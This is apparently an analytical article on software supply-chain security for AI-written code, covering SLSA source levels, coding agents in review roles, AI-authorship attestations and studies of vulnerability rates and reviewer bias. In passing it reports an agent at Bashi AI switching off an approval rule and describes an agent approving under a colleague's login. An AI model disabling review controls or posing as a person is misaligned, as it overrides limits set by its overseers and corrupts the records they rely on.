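Stricter review of either AI-written or human-written code would not have stopped the attack, because the attackers didn't need anyone to approve or merge their pull request. But isolated builds don't check whether the source code is safe, so if a reviewer approves malicious code, a Level 3 platform will package it exactly as written.

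### Four levels for source code

The levels in SLSA's *Source* requirements cover how a change got into the code. Level 1 requires only that the project use version control, so that people can refer to an exact state of its files.

Level 2 requires a history that nobody can rewrite without detection. The platform must also issue signed provenance as changes arrive, recording who made each change, when, and which controls the platform enforced. This partly solves the forged-name problem, because the platform records the account that submitted the commit, regardless of the name in the author field.

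At Level 3, the platform must continuously enforce the organization's own rules, such as a requirement that all tests pass. After an agent at Bashi AI briefly switched off the approval rule, Level 3 would have required the company to restart its claim of enforcement from a later commit.

Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the one a project releases from. SLSA had earlier postponed this requirement because it was so controversial, according to its account of a working session (SLSA, 2025). Large companies often adopt two-party review early, but a project with one maintainer may have no second person to ask. SLSA called two-party review the strongest control against many threats to source code and made it the top level so that small projects could still reach the other three. It also suggested that reviewers focus on security rather than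 argue about variable names.

Level 4 therefore conflicts with the tiered schemes at companies such as Vercel, which merge low-risk changes without a human reviewer. Those companies could present their tiers as their own rules under Level 3, but they couldn't claim Level 4 for a branch that accepts such changes from people. In an example from SLSA's threat analysis, a project exempts documentation from two-person review, an attacker submits a malicious program disguised as a help file, and someone later runs it. SLSA's remedy is to remove the exemption. That is safer, but it means spelling corrections again have to wait for review behind changes to payments.

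### People, robots and coding agents

SLSA defines three of its four source roles as human. An administrator can change a project's security settings and perform other privileged operations. A trusted person has the organization's permission to propose and approve changes. An untrusted person can propose changes or comment on them but can't approve them.

The fourth role is the trusted robot, automation that the organization has authorized "to act in explicitly defined contexts". It must have an identity and codebase that no single person can influence. An organization can permanently exempt a trusted robot from a policy, including two-party review. SLSA's examples are Dependabot and bots that move code between repositories.

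SLSA defines no role for a coding agent. An agent can't be a trusted person, because it isn't human. On a literal reading, it might qualify as a trusted robot if it has its own account and nobody at the organization can alter the vendor's software. But the condition about altering software seems intended to stop one person from controlling what the robot does. An insider can simply ask a coding agent for the code she wants, whereas to misuse Dependabot she would probably have to change its code or take over its account.

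SLSA also suggests that a platform might accept a robot's contributions if the robot's own software has provenance at Build Level 3 and comes from source code at Level 4. For a coding agent, this would be good evidence about the program that runs the model, but it wouldn't cover the model's training or the developer's instructions. razashariff, in *Proposal*, suggested separate levels for agents, the highest of which would require provenance for an agent's code, tools, model and configuration. This would help a team establish which agent it was running, but not that the agent's next change was safe to merge without anyone reading it.

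The exception for robots subjects machines to less scrutiny than people, because a vetted bot can skip a review that every human must go through. Like Meta's recipes, the exception makes most sense for a bot with one narrow job. Augustus included an exception for existing bots in a draft AI policy for the Open Source Security Foundation, which SLSA belongs to.

SLSA's threat analysis is stricter about robots than its list of requirements is. It describes an attacker who takes over a robot account that can submit changes without review, and recommends that two people review such changes, "ignoring the robot". A project that follows this advice has little need for the exception.

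SLSA defines source as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons, without modification", so an agent's code becomes source when a person reviews it. At StrongDM, where people neither write nor review the code, it arguably never does. One could instead treat the developer's written request as the source and the agent's code as a build product, but nobody could then check the product by building it again, because the same request can produce different code each time.

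### Level 4 when an agent writes or approves

A change meets Level 4 if the uploader and a reviewer are different trusted persons, or if two trusted persons review it. Because SLSA counts the uploader rather than the writer, the result depends on whose account the agent uses. The table covers cases where the organization has not given the agent an exception as a trusted robot.

| Uploader | Approval | Level 4? |
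|---|---|---|
| Developer, who wrote the code | One colleague | Yes |
| Developer, whose agent wrote the code | One colleague | Yes |
| Agent with its own account | One person | No |
| Agent with its own account | Two people | Yes |
| Developer, who wrote the code | Agent with its own account | No |
| Developer, who wrote the code | Agent logged in as a colleague | No, but the platform's records will suggest that it does |

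Suppose a developer's agent writes all 120 lines of the login lock and one colleague reads them. If the developer uploads the code, the change meets Level 4, even if she hasn't read it. If the agent uploads the same code from its own account, the change doesn't meet Level 4 until a second person approves it. The difference is partly justified, because a developer who uploads code has at least put her name to it. But a team that gives agents their own accounts, as Manji sensibly recommends, may then need an extra approval. A busy team could avoid that by letting agents keep using their developers' logins, which makes the records less accurate.

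When Copilot uploads a change that a developer requested, GitHub's rule requires a second person to approve it. The developer agreed to the task before the code existed, but SLSA requires agreement to the final version, so on a strict reading the change fails. The team could fix this by having the developer approve the finished code as well, even though GitHub wouldn't count her approval towards its own requirement.

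When a person writes the code and only an agent approves it, only one trusted person has agreed to the change, so it fails Level 4's two-party review requirement. SLSA's robot exception does not appear to cover this case. Its example is a bot that may merge a change two parties haven't reviewed, but the exception appears under the heading of robot contributions, and the bots it lists move or update code. If it also covered AI reviewers, a developer could merge anything she could persuade the reviewer to accept, which would defeat Level 4's purpose of preventing changes by one person acting alone.

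A platform can't easily distinguish the last case in the table from an ordinary review, as Bashi AI found. It identifies reviewers by account, and SLSA neither requires nor encourages projects to link those accounts to legal names. Under SLSA, the organization is responsible for ensuring that nobody controls two accounts that can review.

According to SLSA, Level 4 also doesn't address two trusted people who conspire, an attacker who tricks a reviewer with harmless-looking code, or a reviewer who approves without reading. The platform can establish only that two accounts agreed to the final version.

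### A hypothetical record of AI authorship

SLSA has no standard field for AI authorship, but organizations can add their own properties to a summary attestation if the names begin with "ORG_SOURCE_". A summary attestation records the result of checking more detailed evidence, so users don't have to repeat the checks. The shop might issue the following one for its login lock, though the real format has more fields and uses full addresses.

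```json
{
  "verifier": "shop-source-platform",
  "subject": {
    "gitCommit": "4be1...",
    "sourceRefs": ["refs/heads/main"]
  },
  "resourceUri": "shop/website",
  "verificationResult": "PASSED",
  "verifiedLevels": [
    "SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3",
    "ORG_SOURCE_LATEST_CHANGE_TWO_APPROVALS",
    "ORG_SOURCE_LATEST_CHANGE_DECLARED_AI"
  ]
}
```

The platform signs the whole statement. The example uses Level 3 partly because SLSA's instructions for this field include only levels 0 to 3. They probably weren't updated when two-party review became a level.

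The last property means that the developer chose "mostly AI-written" on a form before merging. The platform blocks the merge if she leaves the form blank, and adds a "DECLARED_HUMAN" property if she chooses the other answer. The words "latest change" are needed because a summary attestation describes the whole state of the code. A property called "AI_WRITTEN" could stay true of every later commit until someone removed the last AI-written line.

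The shop's build system could then apply this policy:

```text
Build this commit for release only if:
  - a platform trusted for Source Level 3 signed the attestation
  - the commit, repository and branch are the expected ones
  - the result is PASSED and the levels include SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3
  - the latest change is either DECLARED_AI or DECLARED_HUMAN

If it is DECLARED_AI, also require:
  - ORG_SOURCE_LATEST_CHANGE_TWO_APPROVALS
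```

The signature covers every field equally, but the evidence behind the fields varies.

| Field | What the platform observed | What someone declared or the shop assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and branch | The hash matches the commit, and the main branch pointed to it | Nothing |
| Source Level 3 | The project's rules remained in force | The rules are worth enforcing |
| Two approvals | Two accounts other than the developer's approved the change | Two people used those accounts and read the code |
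| Declared AI | The developer's account chose "mostly AI-written" | The answer is true |

If the developer chooses "mostly human-written" for the same code, she needs one fewer approval, and the platform will also sign that answer. The signature would prove that she gave it. This could help the shop hold her responsible if it later found out the answer was false, but the build system couldn't detect that. A policy that required two approvals for every change wouldn't need the declaration.

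The platform can observe some AI involvement directly. For example, it could record when Copilot's account uploads a commit, and a team could rely on that record much more than on a form someone fills in.

### Proposals to record more

Attested Delivery proposes copying "Assisted-by" tags from commit messages into the signed build provenance. A script collects the tags during a release build and puts them in a field whose name begins with the organization's name. Software that doesn't recognize the field can ignore it. The build job then signs the record with its own identity, which nobody can fake by editing a commit message.

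But someone can still change the record of AI use by editing the commit message before the build. The signature shows which workflow copied the tags, not whether they were true. A bug like the one that made VS Code add a false co-author could also add a false "Assisted-by" tag, and the build would sign it.

The example also has a technical problem, because its script assembles the whole provenance record inside the build job. At Level 2 and above, SLSA requires the platform itself to generate the provenance, with a few exceptions, so a record made this way would probably not meet that level. A team could avoid the problem by leaving the platform's provenance unchanged and putting the AI tags in a separate attestation.

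OpenFab, an experimental open source tool, starts earlier and records the work as an agent does it. The TODO Group, whose members run companies' open source programmes, describes a June 2026 demonstration in which a user asks for a change in ordinary language. OpenFab turns the request into a specification with criteria that a machine can check, writes the code and runs the checks. If they pass, it signs an "AI bill of materials", a record of how the tool produced the code. A set number of people must approve the change before it can merge. The record includes their approvals and stays with the repository, so users can still check it if the project moves to another platform.

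OpenFab also keeps the agent's standing instructions in a file with its own version history, so a reviewer can see which rules the agent was given. The TODO Group accepts that running the same prompt again can't be expected to produce the same code. The aim is to preserve evidence of what happened, including the checks and approvals, without reproducing the model's decisions.

This record should be better evidence than a tag because the tool that ran the agent also makes the record, so a developer doesn't have to remember which model she used or decide how much help to admit to. But OpenFab can record only work that passes through it, so a missing record, like a missing tag, doesn't show that a person wrote the code.

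OpenFab would also sign a record of success if its criteria for the login lock left out password resets, so the people approving the change would still have to notice the omission.

The TODO Group leaves open what such a record should contain and how much extra work it would create for developers and maintainers. A company that requires its developers to use one tool could collect fairly complete records, but an open source project that accepts patches from strangers would still depend largely on what those contributors disclose.

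## Whether AI-written code has more vulnerabilities

Recording that an AI wrote a change is useful to reviewers only if authorship helps predict the change's flaws. The evidence is mixed. When researchers gave older models programming tasks that people had already done, the models' code triggered more security warnings than the human code in Python and Java, but not consistently in C. Studies of code in real projects disagree on whether people or agents introduce more flaws. This evidence all concerns accidental flaws, so it can't show who is more likely to submit malicious code.

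### Models given set tasks

The best-known early figure is that about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot wrote in security tests was vulnerable. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) attributes it to a test of 89 programming scenarios. The models behind Copilot have changed many times since. Early experiments on people who used AI assistants had conflicting results. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) describes one in which the assistant's users wrote less secure code and felt more confident about it, and another in which they wrote more secure code.

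Newer models still write vulnerable code when given tasks where security mistakes are likely. Surikov (2026), in *Securing AI-Generated Code*, gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 26 descriptions of Python programs, chosen to cover nine dangerous kinds of flaw. One is SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and the program runs it. Two scanners found nothing wrong with 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, 35% from Sonnet 5 and 31% from Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than Sonnet 4.6, so a newer model doesn't always write safer code. Surikov then sent the code back to the models with advice on how to fix it. All four models' code then produced fewer warnings, but 15% to 22% of the fixes introduced a new type of warning.

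Other tests gave worse results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that the vast majority of code snippets from seven AI tools had flaws of high or critical severity. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for routine automation scripts and found exploitable flaws in every one. However, they used Claude Code to look for the flaws, so their result depends on how accurately another model detects flaws.

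*Broken by Default* (2026) relies less on judgement. It used a solver, a program that searches for inputs meeting a set of conditions, to prove that an attacker could trigger 1,055 of the flaws in models' code. Six of the seven flaws it tested on running programs caused crashes. Telling the models to write secure code lowered the average rate of vulnerable code by only four percentage points, to 60.8%. But when asked to review code containing their own proved flaws, the models identified 70 of 89. Although they missed about a fifth, this result makes a blind spot shared by a coding agent and an AI reviewer less of a worry.

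These tests show that nobody should release a model's first draft of security-sensitive code unchecked. They can't show that people would have done better, because no people did the tasks. A developer given the same two-line description might also have left out the safety checks. The failure rates don't apply to everyday work either, since a model that fails on 60% of tasks researchers chose for their risks may fail on far fewer ordinary changes.

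### People and models given the same task

Cotroneo and colleagues made a fairer comparison by starting with 507,044 human-written Python and Java functions from public GitHub projects. A function is a named piece of a program that does one job, and each of these came with a short description. For each function, they obtained versions written from the description by GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. They then ran Semgrep, a scanner that looks for dangerous patterns, on the human and AI versions.

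In September 2026, the same researchers extended the work with 280,518 functions in C, bringing the total to 787,562 (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*). For C, they used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B because they could no longer run GPT-3.5 under the original conditions. The table gives the share of functions in which Semgrep found at least one suspected vulnerability.

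| Language | Functions | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 285,249 | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 221,795 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 280,518 | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

In Java, even the best model had twice the human vulnerability rate. In Python, two models did clearly worse than people, and Qwen did about the same. In C, the rates were close, and people made more of the serious mistakes. Semgrep gave human C code 13,565 warnings in its two highest severity categories, while each model's code got between 5,941 and 11,491. Qwen's low rate in C is partly misleading because about 16% of its answers were empty or broken, and the scanner can't detect vulnerabilities in those.

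Because the humans and the models had the same task, the models couldn't look good merely by getting easier work. But the comparison still favored the humans. Their functions came from published projects, where reviewers and users had had a chance to correct them, while the models' versions were first drafts. The original developers could also see the rest of their project, and the models had only a description and the function's opening line.

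The models may also have had an advantage because their functions were only about half as long. Improta and colleagues think the models often left out error handling and unusual cases, but they couldn't test whether the nearly 800,000 functions worked. The difference in length matters most in C, where each of the three models produced fewer warnings in total than people did. Adjusted for average function length, people had roughly 8 warnings per 1,000 lines and the models had between 10 and 25. Counting warnings per function is fair if both versions do the whole job, but if the models skipped part of it, their lower totals may only mean that they wrote less code.

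The models were also old, so Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026. Semgrep found suspected vulnerabilities in 30.2% of its answers and 22.7% of the human versions. The gap was clear in Python (28.0% against 15.5%), borderline significant in C (46.5% against 40.0%) and small enough to be chance in Java (16.0% against 12.5%). Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, so it can't have kept its warnings down in those languages by writing much less code.

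These rates are high because the researchers chose tasks on which at least two of the older models had made several mistakes, including some of the same kind. A task could qualify even if the human version had no flaws, so the selection may exaggerate the gap. The result is good evidence that a model from 2026 still had some of the older models' weaknesses in Python, but it doesn't show how much worse than people the model would be on ordinary tasks.

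### What scanners get wrong

Most of these studies count scanner warnings, many of which are false alarms. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) describes an early search pattern for unsafe file paths that also matched ordinary lines for loading other parts of a program. This error inflated the count for that type of flaw about 150-fold until Kraishan corrected the pattern.

Using the same scanner on AI and human code only partly cancels out its false alarms, although Improta and colleagues argue that they do cancel out. Suppose 2% of human functions and 4% of AI functions have a real flaw, and the scanner flags all of these plus another 4% of each group by mistake. It will report 6% and 8%. The difference is still two percentage points, but the AI code's flaw rate now looks a third higher instead of twice as high. The difference will be wrong too if a model's style sets off more false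 alarms than a person's, for example because the model often uses a command that is dangerous in general but harmless where it appears.

Scanners also miss flaws. In *Broken by Default*, six widely used scanners together missed 97.8% of the flaws the solver had proved. Scanners are particularly poor at finding mistakes in a program's logic, such as the login lock's resetting counter, because no general pattern matches such mistakes. A comparison based on scanners therefore mostly covers well-known, recognizable mistakes. If models make fewer of these than people do but more logic mistakes, the comparison will make their code look safer than it is.

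### Code in real projects

To find AI-written code that people had put to use, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "with ChatGPT". They collected 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files, over 90% of them from ChatGPT and the rest from GitHub Copilot, Amazon CodeWhisperer and Tabnine. The scanner CodeQL found at least one weakness from a standard catalogue in 861 of the 7,117 files they could analyse, or 12.1%.

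That figure covers all three languages, although Surikov quotes it in a sentence about Python. The rates for Python were higher, at 16.2% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for Copilot. In JavaScript they were 8.7% and 9.0%, and in TypeScript 2.5% and 7.1%. However, Copilot's TypeScript figure is based on just two flawed files.

The study had no human-written files for comparison, so the 12.1% could be higher or lower than the rate for human-written code. People may also have written some of the faulty lines. Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the comment as AI-written, but half of the distances they measured between a comment and the first security flaw after it were more than 43 lines. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) notes the same difficulty, since human and AI code are often interleaved in real projects.

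Kraishan compared pull requests by people with those by five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) from December 2024 to July 2025. The study searched the added lines of 8,933 pull requests for text patterns that suggest any of eight types of weakness. It found at least one pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the humans'. In a larger set of merged changes, projects reverted 11.5% of those by people within 90 days, compared with 6.1% for Codex and 14.5% for Devin. The other three agents were close to the human rate.

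*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) also found that agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as human ones, or slightly less likely. It compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with the same number from people, all in Python projects. Most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

However, these researchers also found that people mostly gave agents repetitive, well-defined jobs. This alone could make agents look safer. Suppose agents do worse on both simple and difficult changes, introducing a flaw in 2% of simple ones and 15% of difficult ones, while people do so in 1% and 10%. If 90% of the agents' work is simple but only half of the people's is, the agents' overall rate is still lower, at 3.3% compared with 5.5%. Kraishan's comparison has a further weakness, because about 70% of the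 agents' pull requests came from projects that contributed no human ones.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They examined commits to 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and followed every added line to see whether someone later changed or deleted it, and why. Overall, developers changed lines written by agents about as often as lines written by people, but they made corrections, usually bug fixes, to the agents' lines at a 46% higher rate.

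The study also scanned the affected files before and after each commit, to avoid blaming an author for a flaw that was already there. Agents' commits introduced more security weaknesses and more libraries with known vulnerabilities.

Unlike scanning, counting corrections can include mistakes of logic such as the counter that resets. Xia and Miller's method is also more precise than Kraishan's. They tracked individual lines, while Kraishan measured later maintenance by counting commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, whichever lines those commits touched. But a correction appears in the data only after somebody notices the problem. If developers watch agents' code more closely, they will find and fix more of its bugs, and the agents will seem worse than they are. The studies also covered different periods, projects and mixes of agents, so both results could be right for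 the code they examined.

### The effect of review on the results

By the time a change merges, reviewers may have corrected or rejected the worst code. Suppose 12% of AI-written changes and 6% of human-written ones have a serious flaw when submitted. If reviewers find and fix 60% of the flaws in the AI-written changes but only 20% of those in the human-written ones, 4.8% of each group will still be flawed after merging, and a study of the merged code would find no difference. If a team relaxed its review of AI-written code because of that result, it would weaken the checks that had made the rates equal.

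Xia and Miller found some evidence that review has this effect. For every 10 percentage point increase in the share of a project's changes that merged without review, agents' code received about 6% more maintenance relative to human code. This doesn't prove that the missing reviews caused the extra maintenance, since projects that skip review may be careless in other ways. Projects with weaker tests also tended to have more of this maintenance, but that could have been chance.

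Human editing has a similar effect. If a developer rewrites the riskiest 30 lines of an agent's code before committing it, a study that labels the commit "AI" will partly measure the developer's skill. To measure how safe the agent's own code was, researchers would need to save each draft before anyone edited it. Counting vulnerabilities in the merged code shows how safe that code is, but the result reflects the combined work of the agent, the developer and the reviewer.

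### When AI-written code counts as human

Studies of real projects usually identify AI-written code by account names and tags, so they count unlabelled AI code as human. Suppose a project receives 100 AI-written changes, of which 12% have a flaw, and 100 human changes, of which 6% do. The true ratio is 2.0. Now suppose the developers don't disclose AI use for 30 of the AI changes, and these are no better or worse than the rest. The "human" group then has 130 changes, and its flaw rate is

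(100 × 6% + 30 × 12%) / 130 ≈ 7.4%.

The labelled AI changes still have a rate of 12%, so the apparent ratio falls to about 1.6.

The result can be much more misleading if people who hide their use of AI are also less careful. Suppose the AI-written changes have 12 flaws in total, as before, but 20% of the 30 hidden changes have a flaw. Six flaws are then in the hidden changes and six in the 70 labelled ones. AI-written code will appear slightly safer than human code, although it is twice as likely to have a flaw.

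| Undisclosed AI changes | Rate in labelled AI changes | Rate in "human" changes | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 6.0% | 2.0 |
| 30 typical ones | 12.0% | 7.4% | 1.6 |
| 30 careless ones | 8.6% | 9.2% | 0.9 |

Tagged code can also look worse than AI-written code as a whole if experienced developers remove the tags and beginners leave them in.

This problem affects Xia and Miller's study, which treated a commit as an agent's if its author name, email address or a tag matched a known agent. If the hidden AI code in the projects they studied was typical, the real gap was larger than the one they found. Correcting the figures would require knowing how much AI code was hidden and how good it was, and AI-code detectors make too many mistakes to provide this. The studies that gave models and people the same tasks largely avoid the problem, because the researchers knew which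 versions the models had written, and the human Python and Java functions came from a dataset published in 2019, before developers commonly used such models.

### Published vulnerabilities

Another approach is to start with known vulnerabilities and trace who wrote the code. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* does this for entries in public vulnerability databases. By 24 March 2026 it had scanned 46,831 security advisories issued since May 2025 and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of which it rated high or critical in severity.

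Dividing 78 by 46,831 gives less than 0.2%, which is not a reliable estimate of AI's share of vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound and not a ratio. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, he said the team hadn't been able to detect AI involvement in the other advisories. The OpenClaw project, for example, had over 300 advisories and seemed to be largely AI-written, but so few traces of AI remained that the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Only 24% of the scanned advisories came with a fix, which researchers would normally need to find the faulty lines and their author.

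InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six cases of vulnerabilities in AI-written code in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. But agents were also writing much more code by March, and people may have been searching it harder for flaws. Nobody can turn these counts into rates without knowing how many AI-written and human-written changes were in use. But the counts do show that serious flaws in AI-written code are reaching released software, which a scanner's warnings about isolated functions can't establish.

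### Differences between languages, models and developers

A rule that treats all AI-written code alike assumes, on weak evidence, that the difference between human and AI code matters more than the differences within each group. In the study by Improta and colleagues, the share of human-written functions with a warning ranged from 3.0% in Java to 8.9% in C. Some of this variation comes from the scanner, Semgrep, which has different rules for each language. But the models also differed within a single language. In Java, DeepSeek-Coder's rate was over three times Qwen's. In Python, Qwen's rate was close to the human rate.

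Agents in real projects vary just as much. Kraishan found suspicious patterns in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of Codex's and 9.5% of Claude Code's, compared with 4.6% of people's. Claude Code's high rate may have more to do with size than quality. Its typical pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, so there was more code that could contain a mistake. When Kraishan counted warnings per line, Claude Code's code was only slightly worse than human code. This part of the study also included only 241 of its pull requests.

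Improta and colleagues drew their human functions from more than 34,000 projects and treated all the developers as a single author, so their results don't show how much individual developers differ. Some may almost never make a security mistake, while others may do worse than every model. A fair test would have to compare the same developers' work with and without an agent, on similar tasks, and report the results for each person. Until someone runs such a test, a team can't assume that an AI label is more informative about a change than the developer's own record.

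### Different kinds of flaw

The kinds of flaw often differ more than the totals. In Python, GPT-3.5's functions were 1.4 times as likely as human ones to have at least one warning, but they had six times as many warnings for command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run commands the attacker chooses. Half of the human warnings were about failing to check for unusual conditions, and Semgrep put nearly all of these in its least serious category. Without this type of warning, GPT-3.5's total would be about three times the human total instead of 1.6 times. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on which warnings a team counts.

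In C, half of the warnings in the human code were for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The models' code had 23% to 51% fewer of these warnings. But it had more for race conditions, in which a program checks something, such as who owns a file, and an attacker changes it before the program acts. Claude Opus 4.8 had similar weaknesses in the later test. Its Python code had 26 command injection warnings, compared with eight in the human code, and its C code had 18 race condition warnings, compared with nine.

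Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kahn and Hastings found 17 kinds of flaw in the chatbots' scripts, 14 of which appeared in scripts from at least two of the three chatbots. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents' security fixes often repeated a few weaknesses, such as injection flaws and unsafe file paths, and that projects merged many of these fixes anyway. These findings give some support to the argument that widespread use of AI could spread one flaw through thousands of projects. They also suggest that a short checklist could catch many of the mistakes.

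But a checklist based on one study may not suit another model or setting. In the Java functions, all three models wrote passwords and other secrets directly into the code more often than people did, and DeepSeek-Coder did so over six times as often. In real pull requests, Kraishan found signs of this mistake in 0.9% of the agents' changes and 2.2% of the human ones. A team that told reviewers to look for exposed passwords only in AI-written code would have missed those in the human changes, where signs of them were more common. Scanning every change would avoid this.

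## How reviewers treat code labelled as AI-written

Even an accurate authorship label may not improve security. A reviewer who learns that an agent wrote the login lock might look harder for the resetting counter, trust the agent and skim, or only think less of the developer who submitted it. Researchers can separate these reactions by showing people the same code under different labels.

### The same code under different labels

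Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 software engineers at Microsoft each review the same four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Each piece had a fictional author, either a junior "Level 1" engineer or a principal engineer, and a commit message ending with a statement that AI had or had not helped generate the code. The researchers randomly paired these labels with the code, so the code itself couldn't explain differences in ratings between labels.

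The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. But participants rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author had a junior job title, and they rated the junior author's competence about 0.18 standard deviations lower. Hiding job titles may therefore do more to make review fairer than hiding AI labels.

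An earlier experiment did find a penalty for using AI. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate a piece of Python code. Those who believed its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. According to HR Reporter's *‘Competence penalty’*, participants rated the quality of the work the same for men and women, so the extra penalty for women applied only to their perceived competence.

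Butler and colleagues explain the different results by who was reviewing. The earlier experiment took place at a large Chinese technology company where only 41% of engineers had adopted AI. Reviewers who hadn't adopted it rated AI users' competence 0.46 standard deviations lower, while those who had adopted it rated them only 0.02 lower. At Microsoft, 97.8% of participants used AI to write code at least occasionally. If Microsoft's users and non-users had judged authors as the two groups in China did, the average penalty would have been

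0.978 × 0.02 + 0.022 × 0.46 ≈ 0.03 standard deviations,

which is too small for the Microsoft experiment to detect. The two results may therefore reflect the same behaviour in different workforces, although the companies surely differ in other ways too.

Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, tested how reviewers treat code credited to an older kind of machine author, the automated repair tool. They gave 37 students in a brain scanner 25 seconds to look at each of a series of real pull requests. People had written all the code, but the labels credited it to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted 78.0% of the changes credited to a machine, 79.7% of those credited to a man and 84.4% of those credited to a woman.

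The differences among the three labels were statistically significant, but mostly because of the higher rate for women. The gap between the machine and the man was under two percentage points, which could easily be chance with roughly 570 reviews per label. Participants also spent the same average time on both, 21.7 seconds. Yet the students' stated opinion of machines was much harsher than their decisions. When asked afterwards about the changes labelled as the machine's, they described them as worse than the human ones 23 times and as better only 8 times, although no machine had written any of them.

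### AI as a helper and AI as the author

These experiments tested different labels. In the Microsoft experiment, a person submitted code written with AI's help, so the label might make a reviewer wonder how much of the change the developer understood. In the students' experiment, AI was the only author, which raises questions about how good the tool is and who will repair the code if it fails.

A result for code labelled as AI-assisted may not apply to code submitted by an AI agent, or vice versa. Butler and colleagues cite Schilke and Reimann, who argue that people trust someone who admits to using AI less than they trust an AI doing the same task alone, because shared authorship makes it unclear who did what. If that holds for code, reviewers could trust a developer who adds an "Assisted-by" tag less than they trust Copilot submitting the same change from its own account. The Microsoft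 experiment can't settle this because it didn't include an AI working alone, so its finding is more relevant to tags than to agents' accounts.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) seems closer to a test of AI as the author. Its 385 participants could accept or reject a suggested code revision, which was labelled as coming from a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions.

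### Whether reviewers noticed the label

Butler and colleagues didn't check whether each participant had noticed the sentence about AI. That sentence was plain text in the commit message, while the author's title was at the top of the page beside a photo. Reviewers who missed the sentence couldn't react to it, so any real penalty could have looked smaller than it was.

But inattention could hide a penalty as large as the one in China only if no more than about 46% of participants noticed the sentence. Such a penalty would be about 0.28 on the scale the researchers used, and their 95% confidence interval excludes an average penalty above 0.13 (0.13 / 0.28 is about 46%). Some participants clearly did notice, because 28 of 238 responses in the optional written feedback mentioned AI when the label said that AI had helped, compared with 7 of 236 when it said that AI hadn't. Reviewers can notice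 a label without mentioning it, so these numbers don't show whether the true share was above or below 46%.

Real commit tags are also easy to overlook, so the experiment's results may apply fairly well to them. The results apply less well to a bright "AI-generated" badge beside the author's name.

### Suspicion and careful reading

A label is useful for security if it helps reviewers tell sound changes from flawed ones. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, 10 of which have a serious flaw. Without a label, a reviewer approves 72 of the 90 sound changes and 4 of the flawed ones. If the label only makes her more suspicious, she might approve 63 sound changes and 3 flawed ones, stopping one more flawed change but also rejecting nine more sound ones. If the label makes her check the right things, she might still approve 72 sound changes but only one flawed one.

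An experiment that measured only the reviewer's approval rate would be misleading, because suspicion would appear to have a stronger effect than careful reading, even though it is less useful. Her approval rate falls from 76% to 66% if she becomes suspicious, but only to 73% if she reads more carefully.

The Microsoft experiment can't distinguish these reactions either, because it reported how many comments reviewers left but not how many planted bugs they found. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* is more informative because the researchers controlled whether each suggestion was correct. They found no clear evidence that the AI label affected how often participants accepted incorrect suggestions or rejected correct ones. Participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often when the code was complex, but there was no clear evidence that this effect depended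 on the label.

This is a form of overtrust, or relying on a suggestion more than its quality deserves. The researchers had expected it because complex code makes people less certain and leaves them less attention for checking, which makes a ready-made answer more tempting. A warning that AI wrote the code doesn't remove that temptation, but splitting a complicated change into simpler ones might, and it would help with human code too.

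One small study found that a label changed how people checked code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants were unreliable at recognizing machine-generated code without help. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants who knew a language model had written the code inspected and repaired it differently, and that some kinds of checking and performance improved. But the participants had to repair the code, while a reviewer only has to decide whether to approve it.

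A label may also affect different reviewers in opposite ways. Huang and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less willing to accept the automated ones. *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), an eye-tracking study, found that people reviewed a patch differently depending on its stated origin, yet were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool. If reviewers respond to code from coding agents in the same way, a label meant as a warning could reassure the least experienced reviewers.

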